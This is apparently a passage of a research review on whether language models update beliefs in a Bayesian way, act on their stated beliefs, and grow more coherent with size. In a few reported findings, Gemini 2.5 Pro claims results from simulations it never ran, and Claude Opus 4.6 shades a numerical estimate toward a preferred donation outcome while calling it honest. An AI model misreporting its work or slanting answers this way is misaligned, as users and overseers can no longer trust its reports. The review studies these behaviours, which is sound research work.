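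Bayes' theorem requires the expected and observed changes to be equal, so the size of the error measures more directly whether a model obeys it. But a small error means little if the model's beliefs hardly respond to anything. The BCC rules out a model whose beliefs never move, since there would be no correlation to report, but it can't detect when all the updates are too small. Researchers should therefore report the BCC together with the slope. An ideal Bayesian would score 1 on both. By that standard, the larger models in Imran and colleagues' study were better at identifying which way the evidence pointed, but were still far from obeying the theorem.

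### Bayesian updates and useful ones

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measure how far a model's updates depart from Bayes' theorem. They compute the posterior that the theorem requires from the model's own prior and likelihoods over a fixed set of four hypotheses, then compare it with the belief the model reports. They call the difference the information processing gap and measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The gap is zero only for an exact Bayesian update.

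Chen and colleagues tried several ways of having models incorporate evidence. With some, the models' updates were nearly Bayesian, while with others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task than exact Bayesian calculation did. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong.

Forcing a model to apply Bayes' theorem to bad likelihoods can make its forecasts worse. Suppose a model thinks two illnesses are equally likely and says that a symptom is nine times as common in the first, when it is only twice as common. For a patient with the symptom, Bayes' theorem applied to the model's figures gives the first illness a probability of 90%, but the right answer is 67%. A model that ignored its own figures and moved to 70% would be incoherent but much closer to the truth. A smaller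 gap between a model's updates and those Bayes' theorem requires means the model is more coherent, but whether its judgment is also better depends on the likelihoods.

Reasoning seems to matter a great deal. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested five open models, three of them with reasoning both off and on, in two settings:

- In 20 Questions, a model tries to identify an animal. The researchers calculate the correct posterior from the model's own judgments of how well each answer fits each animal.
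- In ProteinWorld, a model has to classify a protein using experiments. An AI system makes up the names of the protein classes and experiments, so the model can't have learned about them in training. The prompt supplies the prior and all the formulas needed to calculate likelihoods.

With reasoning off, every model soon drifted far from the correct posterior in both settings. By the end, each model's probability for the true answer was more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's. Newer models often identified the most probable protein but gave it too high or too low a probability.

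With reasoning on, the same models came close to the exact posterior in the simple version of ProteinWorld, whatever the number of experiments. Their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. In the hard version, no formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation, but reported results from simulations it had never run. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and its answers nearly matched the ideal ones.

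ProteinWorld mostly tests whether a model can apply Bayes' theorem to numbers it is given. This skill is useful for a scientific assistant, but a model could have it and still update its own beliefs incorrectly. The 20 Questions results are more relevant to coherence because the model supplies the likelihoods itself. Reasoning reduced the errors of all three models, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. However, 20 Questions may be an easy case, because an answer such as "it doesn't swim" eliminates most of the wrong animals outright and the model rarely has to weigh weak evidence.

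### The martingale condition

Bayes' theorem also restricts what an agent can expect to believe later. The belief that it expects to hold after new evidence must equal the belief it holds now:

E[Cr_new(H)] = Cr(H).

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The forecaster gives dark clouds a probability of 0.42. If she sees them, her credence in rain rises to 0.43, and if she doesn't, it falls to 0.02 / 0.58, or about 0.03. The weighted average is 0.42 × 0.43 + 0.58 × 0.03, which without rounding equals her original credence of 0.2. If she expected her credence after seeing the dawn sky to average 0.3, it should already be 0.3.

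*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) used this condition to test models that learn from examples in their prompt. It imagines a clinical trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could predict the result for patient 51 straight away, or it could first make up results for some of the other 50, add them to the prompt and then predict. The made-up results contain no new information, so the average prediction should be the same either way, and a difference would mean that the model is treating its own made-up results as evidence.

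In the main experiment, Falck and colleagues showed the models 50 flips of a biased coin, had them continue the sequence, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model. When the continuations were 25 flips long, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. The models failed more often when the continuations were 100 flips long. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a version about patients' symptoms and diseases.

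The results on long sequences are less damning than they seem, because a model with a 1% chance of going off track at each flip will do so in 22% of sequences of 25 flips and 63% of sequences of 100. Falck and colleagues raise this problem, and because of it they mostly used short sequences and removed outliers. The short sequences are better evidence, and on them more capable models did no better. On the coin flips, GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4, and the largest version of the older GPT-3 did better than both. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, may explain this. All these models are several generations old, and the experiments didn't let them reason.

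Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B each answer the same question many times in a row, with the model's earlier answers still in its context. A model learns nothing about the question by rereading its own answers, so its average probability for each option should stay the same. In Llama, it drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five answers it had given independently beforehand removed most of the drift, and so did extra training that rewarded the model when its early predictions matched its later ones.

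A settled belief can still be a bad one. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78.0% of the time when asked once, but its average answer over long sequences was right only 50.0% of the time, so its beliefs had evidently become worse as they drifted. Starting the sequences with five independent answers brought accuracy back to 78.0%.

Passing the test is weak evidence of Bayesian updating, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because the martingale condition is necessary but not sufficient. An agent that never changes its beliefs would meet the condition. So would a model that answers "A" with probability 0.6 and "B" otherwise, then always repeats its first answer. Its probability for "A" becomes 1 in 60% of runs and 0 in the rest, so the average stays at 0.6, even though the only basis for the model's certainty is its own guess.

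A related test measures how much beliefs move. For a Bayesian, the average squared change in a credence equals the average fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a credence p is p(1 − p). When the forecaster looks at the sky, her uncertainty about rain falls by an average of 0.038, from 0.160 to 0.122, and her average squared change in credence is also 0.038. An agent whose beliefs move more than this overreacts. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied both tests to reasoning models choosing which experiments to run, and found that the models overreacted to new data. Their first results seemed to overwrite most of what they had believed before. The base models in Imran and colleagues' study underreacted. Since models err in both directions, it would be a mistake to tell all of them to update more.

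### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Linlu Qiu and colleagues, in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, tried to teach models directly to update their beliefs as Bayes' theorem requires. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a user, then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has a fixed weight for each feature, from −1 to 1, and always wants the flight with the highest weighted total. The model has to infer the weights from the user's choices.

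An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with a probability for every combination of weights, updates these probabilities after each choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility. The researchers trained one copy of a model on this assistant's recommendations and another on the flights that users actually wanted.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) later examined these models, mainly the ones based on Google's Gemma-2 9B, in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. Before the extra training, the model agreed with the Bayesian assistant about one time in three, the rate expected from random choice. The copy trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with it 84% of the time, and the copy trained on the true answers agreed with it 69% of the time.

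Imitating the assistant's guesses worked better than learning from correct answers, even though the guesses were sometimes wrong. This is probably because the early correct answers depend on preferences nobody could know yet. After one round, a user who chose a cheap, short flight may care about price, duration or both. The assistant's recommendation reflects the evidence available at that point, so a model can learn to reproduce it, but the user's next choice can't be fully predicted from that evidence.

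The training changed more than the final recommendations. When the Bayesian-trained copy disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and only 17% to its last. For the other copy, the figures were 48% and 26%. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either, as Bayes' theorem requires. Tsvilodub and colleagues could also use linear probes to recover the assistant's beliefs about the user from the internal activity of both trained copies, but not from that of the original model. The probes were more accurate on the Bayesian-trained copy. Transplanting those beliefs into the other copy brought its recommendations closer to the assistant's, but the two still differed. The Bayesian-trained copy seems both to have better beliefs and to make better use of them.

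Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the original study, reports that the gains extended to tasks the models weren't trained on and concludes that models can learn a general skill from such examples. Improvement on another recommendation task would be weaker evidence of a general skill than improvement at weighing medical test results, for example. The simulated users are also more consistent than real ones, because their choices always match their weights. When Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced three of a user's choices with random ones, both trained copies agreed with the assistant significantly less often.

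Qiu and colleagues trained their models only on recommendations, so the models had to infer the beliefs behind them. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes a method that also includes a Bayesian teacher's beliefs in the training text, so a model learns to write down its probabilities before it acts.

Training raised a nine-billion-parameter model's agreement from chance to 84%. A small model that updates badly may therefore be limited more by its training than by its size, and a correlation between size and coherence among base models doesn't show how coherent small or large models could become.

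## Whether models act on their stated beliefs and preferences

A model could give perfectly coherent answers about its beliefs and preferences without acting on them. Expected utility theory is a theory of choice, so an agent satisfies it only if a single set of credences and utilities explains what the agent does. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) makes the related point that coherence alone is not enough to show that something inside a model is a belief.

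### When a probability and a choice conflict

Suppose a model says that the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%. Someone offers it a choice of two free tickets, one paying $100 if it rains and the other paying $100 if it stays dry, and the model takes the rain ticket. At a credence of 0.3,

EU(rain ticket) = 0.3u($100) + 0.7u($0)

EU(dry ticket) = 0.7u($100) + 0.3u($0).

Suppose a model says the chance of rain is 30%, but chooses a ticket that pays $100 if it rains over one that pays $100 if it stays dry. At a credence of 30%, the dry ticket's expected utility is higher by 0.4[u($100) − u($0)], which is positive for any agent that prefers $100 to nothing, whatever its attitude to risk. So if the model has that preference, either it chose using a different credence or it wasn't maximising expected utility.

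Most conflicts between a model's stated probabilities and its choices are less clear. For example, a model that gives a 30% chance of rain might be offered a bet that wins $2 if it rains and loses $1 if it doesn't. At that probability, the bet loses ten cents on average, so the model should decline if it values money linearly. But if it assigns utilities of 0 to losing $1, 0.25 to no change and 1 to winning $2, accepting has an expected utility of 0.3 and is the better choice. To show that a model's choice on such a bet is inconsistent with its stated probability, a researcher has to know the model's utilities or find a test that works for any utilities.

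### Diagnoses that reveal more than the stated probability

*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* looks for conditions under which a model's reported probabilities cannot be the true beliefs of any rational agent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives two requirements that apply whatever the agent's utilities, even if its choices are partly random.

The first is sufficiency, which requires the reported probability to include all the agent's information about the outcome that affects its decision. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them turn out to have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, of whom 20 have it, and clears the other 60, of whom 10 have it. Its reports were accurate on average, but its decisions separated patients with a 50% risk from patients with a 17% risk, so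 it had information that the reported 30% left out.

The second requirement, monotonicity, is that as the reported probability of disease rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that if choices meet both requirements, some nearly rational agent with the reported beliefs could have made them. This doesn't prove that the model has those beliefs, since a model that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could also meet both requirements.

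One study tested GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. For each patient, the model stated a probability in one session. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

All four models failed the sufficiency test on every task. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis first from the model's stated probability alone, then from both the probability and the model's decision. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5% or 6% for the others. On the diabetes task, the reduction was about 30% for Llama and less than 1% for each of the others. Only Llama clearly violated monotonicity, and only on the fever task.

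Imprecise reporting can cause sufficiency failures even when a model acts perfectly on its credences, which makes these failures weaker evidence of a gap between belief and action. For example, a model might act on credences of 25% for one patient and 35% for another but round both to 30% when reporting them. Its decisions would then distinguish between patients that its reports treat as the same. Yamin and colleagues' use of separate sessions adds to the problem, since a model may reach a slightly different view in each one.

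*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* measures how much a model's stated probabilities vary when it is asked about the same case repeatedly. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about each case five times and gave several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically explained about half the variation in the answers. The probability a model states in one session may therefore differ from the credence behind its decision in another.

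The main experiment in that paper allows for such noise. It gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The researchers inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but they were much less accurate for less capable models. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

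Some prompts presented equivalent decisions in different words. A model might be told to act if the probability exceeds one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to take a bet that wins two points or loses one. A model with a credence of 30% and linear utility should decline all three. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept the bet than to act under the other wordings. This difference was largely absent in the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 Terra followed the stated thresholds more closely than Gemma 3 4B or Qwen3 32B did. The sample of nine models is small, but this is some of the best evidence that more capable models act more consistently with their beliefs.

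### Sensible decisions based on inflated estimates

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered each model a series of nine contracts to write Python functions, paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It could see the results of its earlier contracts. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them.

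For each level of past profit, Barkan and colleagues found the estimate above which a model was most likely to accept. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the models' decisions. The researchers conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the models' own estimates.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The model wrote its estimate and decision in the same reply, so after writing "90%" it only had to give a matching decision. A threshold can also predict decisions well for trivial reasons. If a model accepts every contract, a threshold of zero predicts every decision correctly.

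The researchers also derived a utility function from the thresholds. If a model with profit w is indifferent at an estimate p, then

p[u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p)[u(w) − u(w − 1)].

A threshold of 70% therefore means that losing a dollar matters 7/3 times as much as gaining one. Every fitted utility function rises with profit, which Barkan and colleagues count as evidence of rationality. But the equation guarantees a rising function for any threshold between 0 and 1, because its two sides must have the same sign. That result was inevitable, although the thresholds could still have failed to predict the decisions.

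Every model remained overconfident in its estimates, predicting success more than half the time even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions and made about zero profit, the same as if it had accepted every contract. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept about half the contracts and made money, although its estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as strong risk aversion, but it could equally mean that the model's real credences were lower than the estimates it gave. A cautious agent that believes its chance of success is 80% can make the same decisions as a risk-neutral agent that says 80% but believes 50%.

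More capable models weren't reliably better at predicting their own success. When the researchers asked for estimates on 1,140 programming tasks without offering contracts, overconfidence fell with capability among Claude models but not among GPT or Llama models. On longer software repairs, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models did no better than the others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current systems may differ.

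### From observation to belief to action

Playing a game well requires a model to infer what it can't see and then choose the best move given that inference. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested these steps separately in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B. In their simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B, and the opponent picks A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from past rounds. The other games were The Chameleon, in which one player has to hide that he doesn't know a secret word, and a version of poker.

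Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes to read the hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from a model's internal activity, and also asked the model directly. The probes were more accurate for four of the five kinds of hidden fact, and the researchers conclude that models' internal beliefs are better than their stated ones. However, the comparison favours the probes because they were trained on the right answers and the models were not. A similar predictor trained only on the text of the game did nearly as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's probability of choosing A.

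As the games went on, the models' belief updates matched the evidence less closely. The BCC of the internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the A-or-B game and by the third turn of the other two. Measurement error may explain part of this. Mistaking 99% for 98% changes the log odds by 0.70, while mistaking 51% for 50% changes them by only 0.04, so the same error matters far more when beliefs are nearly certain. But random error in the measured updates would lower the correlation without making the updates smaller on average, and Llama's updates went from about the right size to too small. That is better evidence of underreaction than the fall in BCC.

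Sobotka and colleagues then calculated how much a player would earn by choosing the best action given the model's internal beliefs. This did better than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a model that chose the better action with 99% probability would still count as falling short. A better measure is how much of the gap between random and perfect play a model closes. Llama closed only 34% of it, and acting on the probed beliefs would have closed nearly all of the rest. Acting on the models' stated beliefs would also have done better than their actual play.

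Some of these mistakes have nothing to do with beliefs. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half the games one action scores higher whatever the opponent does. In their sample prompt, A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points and B earns 9.6 or 7.9. A model doesn't need any beliefs about the opponent to choose B there, so choosing A isn't a failure to act on them. The models also favoured the letter A. They often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B.

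The sample prompt tells the model to answer with only a letter, so these results are weak evidence about models that can work through the payoffs first. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, had only a small gap between belief and action when choosing between two actions, but a larger one when choosing among three.

### Whether preferences affect advice and effort

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' forced choices, then tested whether those utilities predicted the models' answers to open-ended questions. The share of answers that matched the outcome with the highest fitted utility rose with capability and exceeded 60% in the largest models. How impressive this is depends on the number of possible answers, since guessing would achieve 50% with two and 20% with five. The free responses are also still only statements, which have no consequences for the model.

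A model can fail to act on its stated preferences when it has something to gain. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences models reveal in standard one-off questions with those implied by their play in strategic games. Every model gave the environment a lot of weight in the questions but much less in the games. Models also gave their partner's payoff less weight in the games.

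Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute examined a wider range of behaviour in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They found that five frontier models had highly consistent preferences between entities under two elicitation methods. Without being told to act on these preferences, all five gave donation advice that matched them, even to simulated users with different priorities, and refused requests more often when the requests involved entities they liked less.

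Models' preferences did not consistently predict their performance. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two models were more accurate, by less than one percentage point, when the question involved an entity they preferred. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no relationship. On complex agentic tasks, Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

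*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests effort more directly. The researchers told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. They took the outcomes from the top or bottom third of each model's preference ranking. The tasks were persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese, and a panel of three language models judged the results.

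None of the seven models produced reliably better work for outcomes it preferred on any of the four tasks, even when the outcome was saving 1,000 lives. Two comparisons suggest the experiment could have detected a difference. Telling models to try their hardest improved their work on every task, so they had room to improve. Their work got worse in aggregate when winning would fund something harmful, such as biological weapons, so they weren't ignoring the stakes.

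Equal effort for small and large prizes can still be coherent, though, because an agent with no reason to save effort should do its best for either. The models evidently weren't doing their best by default, since the instruction to try harder improved their work. But part of the change was stylistic, with longer texts and rarer words, so the instruction may have changed the standard the models wrote to as well as their effort.

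### Shallow preferences or steady work

One explanation for these results is that the preferences are shallow. A model may have learned to say which of two outcomes is better without its answers affecting anything else it does. Donation advice fits this explanation because recommending a charity is very close to stating a preference for it.

Another explanation is that training for steady performance keeps the preferences from affecting the model's work. Developers reward good answers regardless of their purpose, so a model that wrote better code for causes it liked would earn less reward on its other code. Developers also train models to follow instructions and to avoid helping with harm, which would explain why encouragement and harmful stakes changed the quality of the essays but preferred outcomes didn't.

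If the second explanation is right, preferences should affect answers that training did not specifically target. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) report several such cases in *Value Leakage*. In one, they asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to choose the activity they had said they preferred in a separate conversation.

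In another experiment, models estimated quantities that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user said they would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In one example, the good cause would get the donation if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated no more than 40 million. In the summary of its reasoning, the model lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest. Most models showed some bias toward estimates that favored the good cause.

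Savage's theory requires an agent's credence in an event not to depend on the prizes attached to it, so this looks like wishful thinking. But a coherent agent that cared more about the donation than about accuracy might also believe 54 million and say 36 million. In both cases, the model's values changed its answer, which wouldn't happen if its preferences were only a pattern in its answers to comparison questions.

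Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This finding conflicts with Slama and colleagues' null result on agentic tasks and needs replication. Many of the biases in *Value Leakage* were small, and the researchers inferred some of the values from the behaviour those values are supposed to explain. The activity experiment avoids that circularity because it measured the preferences separately.

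Screening therefore seems the better explanation for the most capable models, at least for some of their preferences. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a base model as assistants and rewarding only one for working equally well whatever the stakes. If both copies state the same preferences but only the copy without that reward works harder for outcomes it prefers, training is suppressing the effect of preferences on effort. In that case, a developer could not assume that a preference with no effect on today's agentic tasks would stay harmless after further training.

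## Why results from small models may not carry over

In several of the studies so far, larger or more capable models were more coherent. They had fewer circular preferences, contradicted themselves less about negations and, among base models, updated their beliefs more nearly as Bayes' theorem requires. Frontier models are far more capable than the models behind these trends. Concluding that they are also more coherent assumes that the trends continue well beyond the range researchers tested, that they apply to models with different training, and that coherence itself improved.

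### Extending the line

The two Llama 3 models in the study by Imran and colleagues show how far the trend would have to stretch. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) was 0.658 for the model with 1.24 billion parameters and 0.739 for the one with 8.03 billion. If the BCC rises in a straight line with the logarithm of size, it gains 0.100 for every tenfold increase:

BCC = 0.739 + 0.100 × log₁₀(N / 8.03),

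where N is the number of parameters in billions. A model with one trillion parameters would score about 0.95. One with 3.3 trillion would score 1, the highest value a correlation can take, and anything larger would have an impossible score. So the trend has to bend somewhere. This is arithmetic on two points, not a forecast of how a trillion-parameter model would do.

Two points aren't enough to determine where the curve bends. A curve that approaches 1 without reaching it (a straight line through the inverse hyperbolic tangents of the two scores) fits them equally well and gives 0.88 at one trillion parameters. A curve that levels off at 0.75 would fit too. The larger Llama model is 6.5 times the size of the smaller one, while a trillion-parameter model would be 125 times the size of the larger one.

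The slope, which reflects how large the updates are, would lag behind. It was 0.381 and 0.457 for the two models, so the same method gives about 0.65 at one trillion parameters, 0.70 at 3.3 trillion, and 1 only at about five quadrillion. A model with a BCC of 1 and a slope of 0.70 would always update in proportion to the evidence, but by too little. Given even odds and evidence that favours a hypothesis by four to one, it would move to 73% instead of 80%.

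The trend looks solid within the range tested. If we draw a line through the smaller and larger model in each of the five families, the BCC rises by between 0.10 and 0.12 per tenfold increase. But Imran and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating to larger and more capable models.

Even among base models, some failures don't become less common as models get larger. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that 35 base models gave to pairs of sentences. In the hardest pairs, one sentence described something unlikely, such as an explorer giving a car a parking ticket, and the other described something impossible, such as a brake giving the car a parking ticket. Every model gave a higher probability to the impossible sentence in at least half of these pairs, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

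A sentence's probability is not a credence, and "brake" may simply be a more likely word than "explorer" in a text about cars. But the BCC also treats the probability of text as a credence, so it could reflect the same kind of association.

### From base models to assistants

Imran and colleagues tested only base models, but people mostly use assistants and agents. Post-training can greatly change the probabilities used to calculate measures such as the BCC.

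In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to choose between options at set rates, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They repeated each request 200 times and scored the models by half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and target rates. In this example, a model that always chose A would score 0.3, and one that matched the target rates exactly would score 0.

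For OLMo-2, an open model with a published checkpoint from every stage of training, the average distance was:

- 0.236 for the base model
- 0.321 after training on example answers
- 0.411 after training on preferences between answers
- 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

More training alone doesn't seem to be the cause. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued the base model's pretraining on trillions more tokens, scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. The assistant version scored 0.540.

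An assistant seems to keep its base model's knowledge of the probabilities. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o predict the results of 100 opinion survey questions. Its average distance from the real results was 0.22 when it stated the whole distribution of answers at once, and 0.46 when it answered as 100 different respondents, one at a time. A coherence test that relies on repeated sampling could therefore make an assistant look worse than its base model even if the assistant's stated probabilities were just as coherent.

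A related change affects calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence are correct. Unlike coherence, calibration depends on how well a model's probabilities match the world. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) suggest why base models tend to be calibrated. If a model had 70% confidence in a group of answers and only 60% were right, it could predict text better by lowering its confidence in those cases, and training should already have made such an easy improvement.

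They tested this by drawing 50 answers to each question from models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, then grouping answers with the same meaning. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and their calibration did not correlate with their accuracy. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned through maths problems were underconfident, because the most common answer was usually right but appeared in too few of the 50 samples.

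So even very small base models can have a desirable property that later training removes. A study of only base models would miss this loss, however many sizes it included. It is unknown whether later training also removes Bayesian updating, but the BCC trend gives no reason to rule it out.

Some of the loss of calibration comes from how developers score answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer. A model that is 30% sure therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing, and training for a high score teaches it to guess confidently. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number can recover some of the lost calibration. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), earlier research found that assistants' stated confidence was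 better calibrated than their token probabilities.

Post-training can also make choices more coherent. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) had models choose between pairs of lotteries, fitted many kinds of utility function to the choices, and used the best one to predict choices left out of the fit. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions were right 69.6% of the time for the base model and 93.9% for the assistant. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 74.9% and 82.7%.

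The assistants' attitudes to risk also depended more on instructions than the base models' did. On a standard questionnaire about financial risk, the Llama base model scored 31.2 when told to be aggressive and 21.4 when told to be cautious, while the assistant scored 42.2 and 14.7. Developers partly want this, since an assistant should follow instructions. But post-training made the model more consistent under one prompt and more variable between prompts, so it isn't obvious whether the model became more coherent overall.

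The worst fit in Wang and colleagues' study, 60.1%, came from a reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. This may reflect indifference rather than incoherence, because some of the lottery pairs had equal expected returns, and an agent that maximises expected money has no preference between those. If half the pairs were tied and the agent chose between them at random, even the correct utility function would predict only about 75% of its choices.

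Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found the opposite pattern in 20 models. The choices of three frontier reasoning models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected money, compared with below 0.5 for leading conversational models. An agent can be coherent without maximising expected money, but the reasoning models were also much less sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the question described gains or losses.

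Comparisons between open models of the same size suggest that much of the difference in their behavior comes from training in mathematical reasoning. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B behaved like the frontier reasoning models, while the ordinary 7-billion-parameter assistant from the same family did not. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, so this result may not apply widely. Still, a trend across base models of different sizes can't predict a change that comes from a different kind of training.

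### What changes along with size

Even within one family, small and large models often differ in training as well as size. Developers now make many small models by distillation from larger ones, often by training the small model (the student) to match the probability the larger one (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Austen" 60% and "Dickens" 25%, the student learns both figures, whereas ordinary training text would show it only the name that came next.

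The smaller Llama model in the BCC study was made this way. According to NVIDIA's copy of Meta's description of the model, Meta removed parts of a larger network and trained the remainder partly on the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The 8B model is the other one in the pair, so the extrapolation above is based on a model and one of its teachers.

The Falcon 3 pair has a similar problem. Ollama, a service that distributes open models, describes the 1-billion-parameter version as distilled. According to Hugging Face's *Falcon3* (2024), the developers did a single large training run, on the 7-billion-parameter model, then made the 10-billion version by adding layers to that model and training it further.

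If a small model distilled from a larger one inherits some of its teacher's coherence, it will score higher than an undistilled model of the same size. The gap between small and large models would then shrink, and the trend would understate the effect of size. This could happen, since distillation improves other abilities. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) reports that pruned and distilled models score up to 16% higher on the MMLU exam benchmark than models of the same size trained from scratch.

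But not every property passes from teacher to student. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) examined how small models represent truth internally, comparing the distilled Llama 3.2 1B with TinyLlama-1.1B, which has the same architecture and almost the same size but was trained without a teacher. Both scored 0.831 on the study's main probe.

Pythia offers a rough check on whether distillation flattened the Llama trend. Its developers trained each size separately on the same text, without distillation, and its BCC rises by 0.100 per tenfold increase in size, the same as Llama's. So there's no sign that distillation flattened the Llama trend, although two families are too few to rule it out. Distillation may be a bigger problem among newer assistants. Ajayi and colleagues suspected it when GPT-5.4 Mini came out more coherent than the larger GPT-5.4.

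Comparisons between model families mix the effect of size with the effects of other improvements between generations. Qwen 2.5, with 3.09 billion parameters, has almost the same BCC as the older Pythia model with 12 billion (0.667 and 0.681). Better data and training methods apparently made up for a fourfold difference in size. Researchers usually don't know the size of closed models, and a new release may also reason for longer by default. If a new release is more coherent, any of these changes could be responsible.

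### Measuring capability instead

Researchers can compare coherence with capability instead of size, as Mazeika and colleagues did by plotting their results against MMLU scores. This worked when models' scores varied widely. But leading models have scored around 90% since 2024, and some of the questions they still miss have faulty answer keys. A difference of one or two points at the top could therefore reflect a large gap in capability or almost none.

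The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, that combines many benchmarks. In simplified form, its statistical model assumes that a system of capability C scores

1 / (1 + exp[−a(C − D)])

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a is how sharply scores rise with capability. It estimates the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two systems that took different tests, provided that other systems' results connect those tests.

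The formula also shows why an old benchmark stops being useful. Suppose a is 0.2 and two systems have capabilities of 140 and 160. On a benchmark of difficulty 120, they score 98.2% and 99.97%, which are hard to tell apart. On a benchmark of difficulty 150, they score 12% and 88%.

GPT-4o, one of the most capable models in Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering*, scores 128.8 on the index. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026. The gap of about 38 points is approximate because the scores come from different editions of the index, but the trends in *Utility Engineering* still end far below GPT-6 Astra's level of capability.

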